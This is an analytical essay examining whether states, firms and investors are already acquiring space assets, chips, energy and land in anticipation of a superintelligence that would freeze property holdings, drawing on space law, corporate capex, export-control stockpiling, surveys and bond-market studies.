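William MacAskill makes a similar argument about other stars in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). It depends on defence-dominance, meaning that holding territory takes far less effort and fewer resources than conquering it. In the past, defence-dominance ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. If star systems are strongly defence-dominant, and remain so once there is nothing important left to invent, their first owners can keep them indefinitely. Owners might sell or give away some stars, but the final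 distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

MacAskill considers three ways to make that first allocation. Under "finders keepers", the stars go to whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, while an auction gives them to whoever is richest. Some principled procedure might do better, but if its designers got it wrong, their mistake would last as long as either of the other allocations.

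These rules would also encourage different behaviour beforehand, which MacAskill doesn't discuss. First possession would reward building rockets and probes. An auction would reward every kind of wealth, because an owner of farmland or shares could sell them and bid for stars. A freeze followed by an auction of the universe would therefore give people a reason to compete even for ordinary assets that anyone can produce, which a freeze alone would not.

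MacAskill and Moorhouse offer some reasons to expect defence-dominance. Conquering a distant system is less useful, because trade and messages take years, and it takes more resources. A defender could surround its system with a cloud of dust, which would destroy almost anything that arrived at close to the speed of light. An attacker 100 light years away would also see the defences as they were a century ago, and its weapons would need at least another century to arrive.

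But a settler who has just arrived has no dust cloud yet, so a rival who arrived a few years later might win. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they know of no standard treatment of the question. The belief that star systems are easy to defend rests on a few plausible arguments that nobody has tested in detail.

If a boundary-preserving AI kept a copy of itself in every settled system, it could defend weak owners as well as strong ones. The first allocation might then last even if stars were easy to attack.

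### What the law lets anyone own

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the main spacefaring countries have joined, rules out the simplest kind of claim, one made by a country. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which defends the status of space as a commons, quotes Article II's ban on "national appropriation" of space. A country can't make any part of space its own by claiming sovereignty over it, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article I guarantees every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

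Other articles of the Outer Space Treaty let a state control a place without claiming it. A state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches, and it may build stations on the Moon. Visitors must give advance notice, and everyone must act with due regard to the interests of others. A state that put its equipment on the best site could therefore keep rivals at a distance while denying that it owned the ground.

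Governments disagree about who should control resources in space. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own whatever they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Defenders of these laws compare them to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. The 1979 Moon Agreement would put lunar resources under an international regime, but few countries have joined it, and none of the leading space powers has.

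The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, support the American reading. More than 60 countries have now signed, though China and Russia haven't. The signatories agree that extraction isn't in itself national appropriation. They can announce safety zones around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid interference. These zones are supposed to be temporary and allow free access, but critics doubt that the owner of an expensive lunar mine would follow those rules.

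An AI that recorded holdings would have to choose between legal title and actual control. If it went by title, a mining company would own its machines and the ore it had dug up. If it went by control, the company might also get the safety zone around its site, and a temporary arrangement would become permanent on the day of the freeze. People who expected the AI to go by control would have a reason to scatter small installations over the best sites. Such sites are scarce, since water ice and nearly constant sunlight occur together only in a few places near the Moon's poles.

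The law could also change before the AI arrived. A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. *Influencing United Nations Space Governance* describes rule-making as split among several UN bodies with little coordination, while national laws and the Artemis Accords develop outside the UN.

Orbits and radio frequencies come closest to belonging to whoever claims them first. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps a register of satellite systems, and systems filed later generally have to avoid interfering with those filed earlier. A filing costs very little compared with a satellite. In 2021 Rwanda, which has hardly any satellites, filed for more than 300,000.

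To discourage this, the ITU sets deadlines. An operator has seven years to bring its first satellite into use. After that, it has two years to launch a tenth of the constellation, five to launch half and seven to launch all of it, or the ITU scales back its filing. An operator can therefore get priority for a while with a cheap filing, but it needs enough rockets to launch the constellation if it is to keep that priority.

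### Filings, rockets and lunar bases

Recent filings are for far more satellites than are now operating. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse, counts somewhat more than 11,000 active satellites. In the last days of 2025, a Chinese institute filed for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. A month later, SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. Under the ITU's deadlines, keeping the full Chinese claim would require about 19,000 satellites in orbit within nine years.

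Several technology companies want to run AI in orbit. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, the main attraction is energy, because a solar panel in the right orbit gets stronger and steadier sunlight than one on the ground. Google plans to test the idea with two prototype satellites in early 2027. Elon Musk has said that space will be the cheapest place to put AI within two or three years. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX sells launches and took over the AI company xAI in February 2026.

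SpaceX also made about 165 launches to orbit in 2025, roughly half of the world's total, and carried most of the mass. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) argues that firms like SpaceX no longer just carry out missions for states. Governments wrote the Outer Space Treaty to restrain each other, and its ban on "national" appropriation applies less clearly to private companies, although states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

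States are still in charge on the Moon. China plans to land astronauts by 2030 and then build a research station with Russia near the south pole. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the return of American astronauts by 2028 and the first parts of an outpost by 2030. NASA's acting head gave the clearest sign of pre-emptive thinking in August 2025, when he ordered the agency to speed up its work to put a nuclear reactor on the Moon. He warned in the directive that the first country to put one there might declare a keep-out zone and obstruct American plans.

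That official wanted to be early because he feared that if someone else arrived first, their arrival would settle who could use a place. He was not thinking about AI. The satellite operators also have ordinary reasons to move early, since they want customers and don't want to work around a rival's earlier filing. This shows that states and firms already respond to first-come rules in space, but none of it is evidence that anyone expects a superintelligence to freeze holdings there.

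### What anyone could hold when the AI arrived

If a superintelligence arrives within about ten years, people will have taken possession of very little of the solar system. By Moorhouse's figures, everything people have put into orbit around Earth and left there weighs nearly 15,000 tons, about one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower. Two spacecraft have together brought back about 127 grams of asteroid, and hardly anyone objected when the agencies that sent them kept it. Even if the AI respected all such possessions, almost everything in the solar system would still be unclaimed.

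Physical presence is also temporary. Satellites in low orbits usually work for about five years before air resistance pulls them down. An operator keeps its place by launching replacements, so its position depends on its priority in the register and its ability to keep launching. New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* (2023) summarises a RAND report on military first moves, which concludes that the advantage from investing first can also be temporary because adversaries adapt. The report recommends comparing a first move with what would have happened if the actor had waited.

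For missions to other stars, waiting for a faster probe may be better. A probe that leaves for a star 10 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light arrives after 100 years. One that leaves 30 years later at half the speed of light arrives 50 years earlier. A claimant is safe from being overtaken only if its probe travels near the speed of light. If the first probe travels at 99 percent of the speed of light, even a follower moving at light speed would have to leave within about five weeks to catch up.

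MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending a one-kilogram probe at that speed to each of 10 billion galaxies would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. But nobody can collect that output yet, and even with a perfectly efficient launcher, one such probe would need as much energy as the world's electricity use over nearly two days. No state could seize other star systems before it had a superintelligence, so there would be no holdings there to protect on the day of a freeze.

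A head start could matter more inside the solar system. Suppose machines in space use asteroid material to build solar collectors, which power more machines, and the total grows 80-fold in four years. If one party starts with $500 million worth of equipment, a rival starting four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The notes to a Forethought podcast list other advantages of being first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes and the use of material that doesn't have to be lifted from Earth.

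There are three answers to this. Machines that copy themselves in space could presumably do so on Earth too, and rivals who had them would be unlikely to wait four years. A latecomer could also put its collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade the ones behind them, and a boundary-preserving AI would have to decide whether taking someone's sunlight crosses a boundary. Finally, nobody has self-copying machines yet, and AI will probably have to help invent them. In that case, the industrial race in space would begin around the time the AI arrived or later.

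If the AI closed space to new claims, a fleet of rockets would be worth only what it earned in ordinary business. But if the AI left space open and then protected whatever anyone took, the fleet's owner would start with a large advantage, and states would have reason to build launch capacity now.

An early leader probably couldn't shut the others in. Moorhouse looked at whether somebody could block access to space by filling low orbits with debris. If $n$ is the density of dangerous fragments, $\sigma$ the rocket's cross-section, $v$ the speed of the fragments relative to the rocket and $T$ the time the rocket spends among them, its chance of being hit is

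$$1-e^{-n\sigma vT}$$

A rocket leaving Earth crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes, and its chance of a collision there is currently about one in two million. Even if satellite collisions set off a chain reaction that made the zone 500,000 times more dangerous, about 78 percent of launches would get through.

Deliberate sabotage would be worse. By Moorhouse's formula, 4,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized debris would stop about half of all launches if every hit were fatal. Shielding would let more launches through, and the saboteur would have to keep replacing the debris as it fell out of orbit. In *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, a discussion of the note, Moorhouse wrote that the danger had turned out to be much smaller than expected, though there might be better ways to block launches than using debris.

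### Doubts about cheap launches

Large-scale activity in space before the AI arrives depends on much cheaper launches. Avi Parrack, who led Forethought's report on orbital data centres, told the Forethought podcast that these centres depend on Starship, the large rocket SpaceX is developing, cutting launch prices to about $100 per kilogram or less. The lowest list price for SpaceX's existing rockets works out at roughly $1,500 per kilogram.

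A simple calculation shows why the launch price matters so much. If electricity on the ground costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, five years of power for one kilowatt of computing costs about 2,600 dollars. If an orbital data centre weighs 10 kilograms for every kilowatt it uses, launching those 10 kilograms costs 15,000 dollars at 1,500 dollars a kilogram. At 250 dollars a kilogram it costs 2,500, which leaves almost nothing for solar panels and radiators. At 100 dollars it costs 1,000, and the idea begins to look reasonable.

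One reader of the podcast's page called the report far too optimistic. The report's conservative scenario has three Starship flights a day in 2031, but the reader saw less than a 5 percent chance of even daily flights, or of launches at 100 dollars a kilogram, by 2032. Google's engineers have suggested that launch prices might fall below 200 dollars a kilogram by the mid-2030s. People who expect a superintelligence around 2030 therefore have little time to acquire much in space. AI might speed up rocket development, but anyone who came later could use the same AI.

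### Taking away the prize

Nobody would rush to claim space if claiming it early brought no advantage. Several proposals aim to remove that advantage, and most are easier to adopt while space is still nearly empty.

The mildest proposal is to wait. Among his ideas for Forethought, MacAskill suggests limits on taking resources beyond Earth, such as outright bans or a requirement to get approval from many countries. These limits could be temporary, or apply only once AI had begun to improve itself rapidly or the space economy had grown to 1 percent of the size of Earth's. *Outsourcing the final frontier* puts the space economy at more than 600 billion dollars, already about half a percent of world output, although much of that is satellite services and equipment that people use on the ground.

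A limit with a trigger could cause its own rush. If claims made before the trigger remained valid afterward, companies would have a reason to hurry as the figure approached 1 percent. To prevent this, the agreement would have to deny such claims priority from the start, as Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty does in Antarctica.

MacAskill proposes that any new space law or treaty include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also suggests that agreement may be most feasible on questions that aren't urgent, such as this one. Governments would give up nothing they can use today, and none of them can be sure of reaching other stars first. But MacAskill admits that the people who matter don't take the subject seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space within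 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely.

Enforcement would be uneven. Rocket launches are easy to see, but thin solar panels turned edge-on to Earth would be very hard to spot beside a distant asteroid. An AI strong enough to enforce a freeze could presumably watch asteroids too. Until such an AI existed, a ban would rely on governments monitoring launches and launch companies.

Another approach is to give space away before anybody takes it. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revive an idea from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. On "Inheritance Day", every person alive would receive an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in the universe. The shares would be permanent and tradeable, and people would have to provide for their children from their own shares. Drexler wanted automated defences, which he called active shields,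 to protect people from aggression and theft, much as a boundary-preserving AI would.

Peterson and colleagues give two reasons for dividing unclaimed resources equally. Once machines outperform people at everything, people will need capital to have anything to trade, and unclaimed resources can supply it without taking property from anyone. Equal shares would also avoid the waste of homesteading. If everyone has clear title from the start and trading is cheap, the resources should end up with those who can use them best, whoever received them first.

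Peterson and colleagues see two practical problems. The first is that most people have no experience of managing capital, so they propose releasing the shares gradually from a trust. This would partly answer the worry that poor or badly informed people would sell their galaxies cheaply, as many Russians did with their shares in state companies. The second is that nobody knows how to define an equal share, because people will disagree about what an asteroid or a distant galaxy is worth. Dividing space among eight billion people is much harder than dividing it between two, where one can divide and the other choose.

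An equal division would also weaken the incentive to rush for resources on Earth, since owning farmland or chips wouldn't increase anyone's share of space. Two incentives to act early would remain. The plan covers only unclaimed resources, so a company that had claimed an asteroid beforehand might keep it, and its owners would still get equal shares of everything else. The designers would have to cancel such claims or deduct them from the owners' shares. And if governments announced the day more than nine months ahead, parents would have a reason to have another child before it.

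## Whether today's buying of computing power, energy and land shows such anticipation

If states or firms were already preparing for a freeze, they would mostly be buying things on Earth, since almost nothing else is for sale. Technology companies are certainly buying a lot. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than 210 billion dollars on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of it went on data centres and their equipment. The four companies expect to spend 720 to 740 billion dollars over the whole year, and more in 2027.

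What the companies buy and what they rent is better evidence of their motives than how much they spend, since the amount alone doesn't show the reason for it.

### Chips, buildings, power and land

Google spent 51.4 billion dollars in the quarter, nearly all of it on technical infrastructure. About 65 percent of that went on servers and networking equipment, which Google generally expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If the superintelligence arrived in 2033, servers bought in autumn 2026 would be past their expected lives, and there would be little left to protect. But someone who expected it within two or three years, as some people at AI companies do, would expect their servers to still be working when it arrived.

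Much of what the companies have secured is either leased or not yet bought. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had commitments of 1.08 trillion dollars at the end of September, some extending past 2031. Of this, 924 billion was for future purchases, and most of the rest was for leases that hadn't started. Meta owns only 20 percent of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost 41 billion dollars, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029.

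Power contracts often work the same way. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, and in 2025 Amazon agreed to take up to 1,920 megawatts from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant until 2042, but neither company bought the plant. An AI might count long contracts as holdings, but a company that expected what it owned on a particular day to fix its share of the future would surely prefer to own assets outright. Yet Meta has left four fifths of two very large projects to other investors.

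Land is a very small part of the cost of a data center. Meta's Louisiana site covers about 2,250 acres, and in 2025 the company put the cost of the buildings and their long-lived equipment at about $27 billion. Even at $50,000 an acre, the land would cost about $113 million, less than half a percent of that. Suitable sites with a good grid connection are scarce, but the companies spend nearly all their money on things that manufacturers can make more of. The formal models suggest that people expecting a freeze would also want things in fixed supply.

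### The reasons buyers give

Expected profit is the most commonly given reason for these purchases. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Jassy said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity wouldn't last that long. His reason for spending quickly concerns customers rather than ownership.

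Companies also fear shortages. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft had just cut its spending forecast for the year by 5 billion dollars because suppliers were late delivering capacity. A buyer in that position orders early and signs long contracts, much as Alphabet has done.

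Governments are more likely to cite national security. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land for AI data centres, partly so that companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States. President Trump replaced the order that July but kept the plan to use federal land. Both administrations wanted the land as a means of winning the AI race.

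None of these reasons depends on shares of the world's wealth becoming permanent. Fitzgerald counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence in its quarterly results and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Executives choose their words for shareholders and might keep a stranger reason to themselves. But shareholders were unhappy with the reasons they were given. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to 62 billion dollars, and Alphabet's shares lost almost 13 percent in a day, partly because of slow growth in its search business. Investors might have forgiven the spending more readily if they had seen data centres as a claim on a permanent share of the world's wealth.

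An expected freeze could still affect total buying without anyone noticing. It could determine whether companies build their least promising data centres, and no company publishes a list of those.

### Chinese chip orders before export controls

American export controls have given Chinese companies a reason to buy certain chips before a cutoff date, because the controls block later purchases but let the companies keep the chips they already have.

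The first controls, in October 2022, barred sales to China of the best chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, including the A800, and Chinese companies soon feared that Washington would bar those too. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of processors for 2024. On 17 October, Washington published rules that covered the A800 and gave sellers 30 days to comply. Six days later it told Nvidia to apply them at once, so the chips due in 2024 needed a licence. In November, Tencent said it had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its AI model.

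Chinese companies bought ahead of American restrictions twice more. Reuters reported in August 2024 that companies including Huawei and Baidu had been stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, since early that year. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. The United States restricted sales of the memory to China that December. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least 16 billion dollars' worth of the H20, a later Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. The United States imposed a licence requirement on 9 April. Nvidia sold 4.6 billion dollars' worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month and couldn't ship another 2.5 billion dollars' worth.

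Companies will spend billions of dollars when they expect a cutoff within months, even if they don't know the exact date. They can also misjudge the timing, and an order that hasn't arrived when the cutoff takes effect is worth little. Similarly, if a superintelligence froze existing holdings, a contract for chips due next year might not count as holding chips.

The orders don't show how much of the buying was due to the cutoff. Chinese demand for AI chips was growing quickly anyway, first after ChatGPT and then, in early 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company that used its chips immediately might have bought them even without the threat of controls.

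Chips that a company stores are better evidence, because storing them is expensive. Suppose a chip costs 100 and loses 30 percent of its value in a year, the rate that Trammell and Patel cite. If a company buys it a year before it needs it, the chip will be worth 70 if there are no new export controls, or 140 if controls double the value of chips already in China. Buying early then pays on average only if the chance of controls is at least 43 percent. A company that knowingly stockpiles chips on these terms must be fairly sure that controls are coming.

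Even so, these companies feared they would be unable to buy later, whereas a boundary-preserving AI might still let owners sell what they had. The Chinese orders are evidence that firms act before a known deadline, but not that they expect anyone to fix their shares forever.

### Talk of a "permanent underclass"

The belief that shares will become permanent is easier to find among people who work in AI than in what their employers tell investors. In the New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, the journalist Sun (2026) writes that most people Sun knows in the industry think the median person is "screwed". They worry that ordinary people will lose their economic leverage as AI takes over their jobs.

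The newsletter post *The Permanent Grind Class* describes the idea in almost the same terms, as a freeze in class positions once AI can fully replace human labour, with the rich owning the machines and everyone else waiting for welfare. According to the post, the highest earners in technology now ask how much money they need to survive rather than how much they need to retire. The post acknowledges clear flaws in the prediction.

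This is close to the second and third steps of the argument for a rush, but the mechanism is different. Here, people's positions become fixed because nobody can earn their way up any more. This doesn't require an AI that guards property, and a government could still tax the rich. The post describes people responding mostly by working harder and earning more, which fits an ordinary fear of unemployment just as well.

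Two surveys offer opposing evidence on whether such fears change saving. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* uses a national survey of about 1,300 American household heads, from December 2024 and December 2025. After adjusting for income, age and other differences, workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year.

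This result may still be consistent with a rush to accumulate, because the survey defined saving as money that people neither spend nor invest. Someone who moved money from a bank account into technology shares would count as saving less. Workers in financial trouble may also be unable to save. In 2025, 35 percent of respondents who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11 percent of those who could afford the same. The result also rests on a small group, since only about a tenth of respondents that year were afraid for their own jobs.

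*Threats of AI?*, by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, found that workers in Luxembourg who saw more risk from AI and other advanced technology paid more into voluntary pensions. The effect came mainly from people in less stable kinds of job. They seem to be saving for a bad year, as people did long before anyone worried about AI.

Neither survey asked whether people thought their place in the distribution of wealth was about to become permanent, which is the belief that matters here. A general survey would include very few of the founders and engineers who hold that belief, but a few thousand rich people acting on it could affect the prices of some assets even if nobody else changed their plans. A better study would ask people in the industry how likely they think such a freeze is, then track what they buy over several years.

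### What expected growth should do to interest rates

Bond markets register the expectations of many more people. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise sharply. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save today and may want to borrow. If everyone feels this way, rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody has little reason to save either. A simple version of the relationship is

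$$r=\rho+x+\gamma g$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $x$ the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ the growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With impatience of 1 percent, no extinction risk and $\gamma=1$, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31 percent.

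Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. In the forum post that became the paper, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They wrote that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in that time, or investors were badly wrong.

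Uncertainty weakens this inference. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 2 percent for 30 years or jump to 30 percent after 15 years. With the same impatience and the same $\gamma$, a 30-year bond yields 3 percent if they rule out the jump, about 3.3 percent if they give it a 10 percent chance, and only 5.3 percent at even odds. A bond is worth most if the boom never comes, so its price mainly reflects that case. If investors gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance, the effect would be very hard to see in the level of interest rates.

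Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. People have less reason to save if growth just means more of what they already have, but they might save hard if it brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as an extra century of healthy life, so that they can afford them.

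Real rates have risen. Ten-year inflation-linked American government bonds yielded about minus 1 percent at the start of 2022 and around 2 percent in 2025. But central banks raised interest rates in 2022 and 2023 to fight inflation, and governments have borrowed heavily, both of which may have contributed. In June 2026, *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026) still described the interest rate as high and named demand for AI investment as one cause. American rates have stayed far below the 10 to 16 percent that Maresca's model gives for short-term loans when future shares depend on wealth.

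### How bonds react to new AI models

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so how rates move when AI news arrives is more useful evidence. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell on average, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. By the simple reasoning above, an impressive new model should have raised them.

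Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, and the changes around the other 13 were small enough to be chance. To test whether the fall around the 17 could also be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Drops as large as the real ones were rare, especially when measured within 15 trading days. Another method, which shifts all the dates together, gave a weaker result over the longer window, and dropping certain sets of two or three releases can make the effect statistically insignificant.

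Bond investors seem to react to news about AI timelines, but it is much less clear why. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event such as extinction by about 0.1 points. If the growth effects of all 30 releases added up, investors would have cut their forecast by about 1.5 points in three years, wiping out most of the growth forecasters usually expect. That seems very unlikely, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations.

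One explanation is fiscal. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes American government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending barely changes. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion. Good news about AI would then lead investors to accept lower yields. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the cost of insuring against an American default, which is mild evidence against this explanation.

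The other explanations concern who gains from AI. If AI mainly enriches people who already own a lot, and the rich save more of their income, more savings will go into safe assets and yields will fall. Maresca has suggested in a newer paper that good news about AI may lead the people who set the price of safe bonds to expect to consume less, because the gains go to the owners of riskier assets. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, looks separately at open models, which anyone can download. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open ones. That would fit the idea that yields depend on how concentrated the ownership of AI will be, although other differences between the models could explain it.

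An expected freeze could also produce the pattern, since in Maresca's original model the extra saving would pull interest rates down if loans counted towards a household's share. If loans didn't count, the same belief would push rates up. The direction of rates therefore can't show whether people expect a freeze, particularly when three or four ordinary explanations also fit the data.

### Caballero's speculative boom

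A July 2026 revision of Caballero's paper sets out, step by step, a more complete rival explanation in which companies overinvest in AI without anyone thinking about frozen shares.

AI capital, such as a data centre, does tasks that workers used to do. Each new machine normally adds less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use them. But AI capital does the labour itself, so the return on capital stays level until the economy runs into limits on data, power or organisation. Income also shifts from workers to owners, and in the model owners save more as they get richer. Their saving lowers the interest rate, which makes a large stock of capital cheaper to hold. The economy can therefore settle in either of two lasting states, one with little AI capital and a high interest rate, and one with a lot of AI capital and a low rate.

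If investors judge returns correctly, an economy that starts with little AI capital stays there. It takes a period of excessive optimism to get out. Let $x_t$ be the extra yearly return that investors wrongly believe AI capital will bring. They learn from disappointing results, so the belief fades:

$$x_t=\frac{x_0}{1+h_0t}$$

Here $h_0$ is how quickly they learn at the start. While the belief lasts, it raises the price of capital, and companies build more. As the capital stock grows, less optimism is needed for building to continue, until the stock passes a threshold and none is needed.

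The boom succeeds if capital grows enough before investors' optimism fades. Suppose investors start by expecting an extra 4 percent a year and learn at a rate of 0.25. Their expectation falls to 2 percent after four years and 1 percent after twelve. Suppose also that the boom requires an expectation of at least 3 percent at the start, and that this minimum falls steadily to zero as the capital stock doubles. Then capital must have grown by at least a third after four years. If it grows more slowly, the optimism runs out and the economy returns to where it began. If it grows fast enough, share prices still drop eventually, but the data centres remain and wages are higher than before, even though workers receive a smaller share of total income.

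Caballero's model fits much of what is happening, including heavy investment, high share prices and high interest rates during the build-up. It also fits the fall in long-term yields after good news, since such news suggests a future with more capital and lower rates. All the investors in the model are alike, including in their beliefs, so none of them is trying to get ahead of another. The model's numbers are illustrative, not fitted to data. It shows that a boom like this one can happen without anyone expecting a freeze, but it doesn't rule out that some investors today expect one.

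Disappointing returns should help distinguish the two explanations. Investors who are too optimistic will cut back, while those who expect a freeze soon would be less bothered by a few bad years, because they want to own the assets when it happens. Returns haven't clearly disappointed yet, since revenue from Google's cloud business has more than doubled in a year and Microsoft's grew by 48 percent. The four big technology companies plan to spend more in 2027 although three of them had negative free cash flow last quarter, but this isn't yet clear evidence that they expect a freeze.

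### Telling the motives apart

Several other tests could help. The table sets out how a buyer with each motive would probably behave.

| Reason for buying | Holds assets idle | Pays extra for scarce assets with no present use | Buys more if AI seems nearer | Buys less if the AI will recognise only past holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fear of shortage | Yes, until needed | No | Yes | No |
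| National security | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Expected freeze | Yes, if cheap to hold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Idle assets would at least rule out immediate profit as the reason for buying them. Current shortages suggest that most data centres are busy, but some chips are idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Microsoft didn't intend to leave those chips idle, so a researcher would have to find out why an asset was unused. The test would work better for land and mining rights, which cost little to keep. But mining companies have always held deposits they don't plan to dig for decades, so only an unusual increase in these holdings would suggest anticipation.

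A researcher could compare the price of remote desert, which is scarce but has no present use, with that of similar land beside a power line, which data-centre developers want. If the price of the remote land rose too, and rose most where technology investors were buying, profit from data centres would be a poor explanation. But higher interest rates could hide the effect. Land that earns 5 a year is worth 100 when the interest rate is 5 percent and 83 when it is 6 percent, so a one-point rise would more than cancel a premium of 10 for a possible freeze. People who expect early wealth to last also disagree about whether land is worth buying.

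The bond studies above applied this test to news about AI timelines. The results show that investors pay attention to AI, but they don't separate the motives in the table, because each one gives a reason to buy more when AI seems nearer. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the American stock market as a whole and at Nvidia, and found no consistent reaction in either. Applying the test to assets in fixed supply would reveal more. It could use shares in companies that own land or mineral rights, since farmland itself doesn't trade every day.

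The best test would use news about how an AI would treat property, much as List and colleagues used the map of owl habitat in Arizona. The most useful announcement would be about the baseline date. Suppose a leading laboratory and the American government credibly committed to recognising only what people had held in 2025. Anyone buying land to have more of it when boundaries are frozen would stop, and the price of remote desert should fall, while companies buying chips to serve customers would carry on, as would armies.

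News that the AI would protect property in general is less useful, because even an ordinary investor values a building more if nobody is going to confiscate it.

But there has been hardly any news of this kind. None of the 2026 proposals from Amodei, Altman and Brockman promises to protect existing holdings or sets a date for recording them. Neyman and Dalrymple have described AIs that would guard boundaries, but blog posts by researchers are unlikely to move the price of land. If a laboratory published a rule on property, even a tentative one, economists would have a date to study and buyers would have their first firm reason to act.
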